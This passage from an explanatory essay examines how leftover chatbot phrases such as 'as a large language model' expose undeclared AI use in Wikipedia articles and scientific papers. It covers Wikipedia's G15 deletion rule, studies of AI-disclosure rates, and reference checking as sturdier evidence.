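Wikipedia's editors made similar reasoning into a rule in August 2025. Deleting an article there usually takes a week of discussion. In a speedy deletion, one person flags the page, and an administrator who agrees that it meets a listed criterion deletes it without discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes the two grounds in the new criterion, G15, either of which was enough:

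- The page contains "communication intended for the user", such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" or "as a large language model".
- Its citations are clearly wrong. They may lead to books or papers that don't exist, or to something irrelevant, like a paper on a beetle species in an article about computer science.

The main reason for the rule was speed, since a chatbot can write a bogus article much faster than volunteers can discuss one. Ilyas Lebleu, who helped write the criterion and cofounded a volunteer group that cleans up AI text, said earlier proposals had struggled because most signs of AI writing aren't clear-cut. People use em dashes and bulleted lists too. Text addressed to the user is much better evidence of a chatbot. More importantly, Lebleu thought, a user who missed it could be assumed to have reviewed nothing else, which made the page "about as useful as white noise".

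The assumption that leftover chatbot text means nobody checked the work is a little too strong. The researchers who left a button label in their paper after using ChatGPT to edit their English may have checked their data carefully. The assumption is still sensible for Wikipedia, where an administrator can restore a page deleted by mistake. A retraction does more damage to a researcher, so a journal should treat leftover text as a reason to investigate.

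Wikipedia's policy says that stylistic signs "should not, on their own, serve as the sole basis" for a speedy deletion, as The Verge reported in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*. A high score from an AI detector isn't a valid ground either, according to Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing.

The wording has changed since. In early 2026 the criterion was still called "LLM-generated pages without human review" (LLM stands for large language model). According to Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, it applied to a page if only a language model could plausibly have written it and editors could assume that nobody had reasonably reviewed it. That March, Wikipedia banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, apart from translation and basic copyediting of one's own work.

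*Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026), published in Wikipedia's own newspaper, reported that by late August the criterion covered "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and listed more technical indicators. The new name doesn't mention review, which fits the ban, since an article written by a chatbot breaks the rules even if the user has read every word. A phrase like "I hope this helps", which under the old name mattered because it suggested that nobody had checked the page, now matters mainly as proof that a chatbot wrote it.

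Few deletions depend on Wikipedia's G15 rule, though. The site's information page on large language models calls speedy deletion under G15 "exceptional" because its conditions are technical and seldom apply. Lebleu described the rule from the start as a "band-aid" for the most obvious cases.

According to Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors can now revert a user's edits to existing pages without reviewing each one, once that user has an established history of AI use. A leftover chatbot phrase in one article might help establish such a history, and so lead to the removal of other text that contains no such phrase.

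### What a quick proofread removes

Deleting "regenerate response" from the blended learning paper before submission would still have left its 18 unverifiable references in place. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing warned in late 2025 that polished AI text may lack the surface defects and still have the deeper problems. It asks editors not to treat the signs as the thing to fix, because that "could just make detection harder". An editor who deletes a chatbot's closing offer without checking the sources makes a bad article look better, and journals do the same when they silently delete a button label.

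Glynn thinks the first 500 cases in his collection are probably a small fraction of undeclared AI use in the literature, and that much of the rest may be undetectable. He therefore concludes that publishers must enforce their rules in the cases they can detect, which he calls the best defense now available. Teixeira da Silva, also writing in 2024, called detection by leftover text unsustainable. Both can be right, because enforcing the rule against a paper that contains "As of my last knowledge update" takes a publisher little effort, but it can't be the long-term plan when authors can delete the phrase and developers can stop their models from writing it.

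If one counts only papers, removing leftover text would hide little more AI use. By the earlier rough estimate from Crotty's figures, one AI-assisted article in 12,700 has a trace that somebody has found. If all the traces vanished, a phrase search would miss all 12,700 articles instead of 12,699.

Counting papers equally may understate the loss, because a paper with leftover text could be much worse than the others. Lebleu assumes this, and researchers could test it by checking the references in the 768 papers Glynn had collected by late 2025 and in other papers from the same journals and years. In the large *Lancet* study, about one biomedical paper in 880 had a fabricated reference. At that rate, Glynn's collection would contain about one such paper. Finding 50 would suggest that leftover text is a good guide to which papers need checking. The comparison papers would be essential because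 a journal that misses leftover text may also miss invented references in all its papers.

### If chatbots stop writing the phrases

The effect on undeclared AI use depends on what the author would have done with the chatbot's reply.

| What the author does | If the reply mixes in text for the user | If the draft is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes it unread and doesn't declare AI use | The text may expose the author | No phrase exposes the author |
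| Deletes the chatbot's remarks and doesn't declare AI use | No phrase exposes the author | No phrase exposes the author |
| Declares AI use | Readers know, but may also find stray text | Readers know |

Removing leftover text helps conceal AI use only for authors who are hiding it and were careless enough to leave the text in. Someone who sets out to deceive a journal is unlikely to leave "Certainly" in the first line. The phrases are therefore poor deterrents, because an author who hears about the battery paper learns to delete the opener, which is much easier than declaring the chatbot or checking what it wrote.

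Searches for leftover chatbot text may catch the wrong people. A researcher who reads English with difficulty has a better reason than most to ask a chatbot for help, and is probably more likely to miss a stray English sentence in the result. But a fluent writer who has a chatbot invent a literature review can delete any stray sentences in seconds.

Developers could in theory leave the phrases in to expose undeclared AI use. But any user can delete them, and when users don't, readers have to put up with them. For example, a case report that breaks off into an apology doesn't help the parents of a sick child. If society wants AI text to carry a mark, the mark should be designed for that purpose and be harder to delete, by accident or on purpose, than a sentence at the top.

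A clean draft can even reduce errors if it comes with a separate note, like the one about the date in Dana's email. An author who learns from the note that the chatbot couldn't confirm two references can look them up before submitting.

### How often authors declare AI use

Honest declarations would make the phrases unnecessary as evidence. Two studies have measured how often authors make them, with very different results.

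He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified the AI policies of 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their fields in a widely used citation ranking. One language model sorted the policies into categories, another checked its work, and people settled the disagreements. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, 2 allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy the researchers could identify. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

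He and Bu then estimated the share of AI text in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published from January 2021 to June 2025. Like Liang and colleagues, they made estimates only for groups of papers. The share rose just as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one.

Peking University researchers He and Bu searched the methods sections and acknowledgments of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 declarations of AI writing assistance. The declaration rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025.

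Their ratio of 40 papers with signs of AI use to each declaration is for that last quarter, and it is imprecise because it divides the estimated share of AI content, which must have been about 17 percent, by the share of papers with a declaration. If chatbots had modified a few sentences in most papers, far more than 40 papers would have used AI per declaration. The true ratio could also be lower, because the search may have missed some declarations. Many journals want them in a separate section before the references, and a few collect them only in the cover letter or submission system. Some of the undeclared use was probably language polishing, which authors may not have realized they had to report.

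Two-thirds of the 76 declarations appeared in journals with an AI policy, and about 70 percent of the journals had one. This is roughly what would happen if the policies had no effect on disclosure, although a proper comparison would need the number of papers in each group. He and Bu are more hopeful. They point to the rising rate and suggest that the policies may be leading some researchers to be more open. They also note that they don't know when each journal introduced its policy, and that recent policies may not have had time to work.

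Computer scientists seem to disclose AI use far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 40 percent of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, and in 64 percent of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The ICLR figure is about 150 times the rate He and Bu found for early 2025.

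Differences in honesty can hardly explain a gap that large. The conference papers are more recent, and their authors work in a field that builds these tools and is unusually open about using them. The 64 percent also includes some statements that AI was not used, so the share of authors who admitted to using it is somewhat lower. Most of the journals had disclosure policies, as did both conferences, so a policy alone isn't enough to get authors to disclose. How prominently the question about AI use appears at submission may matter more, though neither study tested that.

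Mohapatra and Pruthi also analyzed the contents of 13,867 of these statements and compared them with what researchers want to know. For the comparison, they asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it is to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks, at different levels of human involvement, from 1 (not necessary) to 5 (always necessary). The average rating was 2.95. Respondents thought disclosure was usually necessary when AI had proposed hypotheses or generated synthetic data, sometimes necessary when it had drafted parts of a paper, and rarely necessary when it had edited for readability. They wanted more disclosure when the human had done less of the work.

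Authors most often disclosed polishing text and editing code, which the survey's respondents considered less important. Respondents also expected authors to accept responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but authors didn't do so in 98 percent of the EMNLP statements and 77 percent of the ICLR ones. Only 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had a disclosure policy. Most of them borrow from the policies of the four big professional societies, none of which specified what details a statement should include.

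A declaration can also be true but tell the reader little. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* describes a paper whose authors disclosed using an AI tool for "partial language editing" and said they had reviewed the content. The paper cited a nonexistent article credited to one of Retraction Watch's founders, but a disclosure of language editing would not lead a reader to check the references.

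### Evidence that doesn't depend on a phrase

Reviewers could try to recognize AI text by its style, but most people are bad at it. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing cites a 2025 study in which people did no better than chance. In another study, a group of experts caught 90 percent of AI texts and wrongly flagged only 3.3 percent of human ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 papers were AI-written, the experts would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 30, so a quarter of their accusations would be false. A false accusation is far less likely when a paper contains "as an AI language model" and has no legitimate reason to quote a chatbot.

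Checking references is more promising, and *PLOS One* now acts on bad references even in papers where it reports no leftover text. A February 2026 notice, also titled *Retraction*, concerns a paper on predicting natural gas prices in which 21 references didn't appear to support the statements that cited them. The first author acknowledged that the team hadn't declared its use of AI tools to polish the language and sort text. Another *Retraction*, from July 2026, lists eight references that the journal couldn't retrieve and eight more that seemed irrelevant where they were cited.

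Software can look for references that don't exist, as in the *Lancet* study, but when a source does exist, someone still has to read it to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it. A bad reference doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote anything, since people were citing papers they hadn't read long before 2022.

A false reference matters more to a reader than how it got there. This also makes it more durable evidence than an opener such as "Certainly". When developers train a model to stop writing that opener, the clue disappears but any errors in the draft remain, whereas training it to stop inventing references would remove both the clue and the invented references.

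When a check finds a problem, the editor can ask the authors how they used AI. Wikipedia's information page on large language models gives the example of an editor who has created many articles and, when asked, says AI generated them. The natural gas paper's first author also admitted using AI, whereas the blended learning paper's authors mentioned only Grammarly. A journal could ask authors in that position for their saved chatbot conversation, which would show whether they had requested a grammar check or a list of references.
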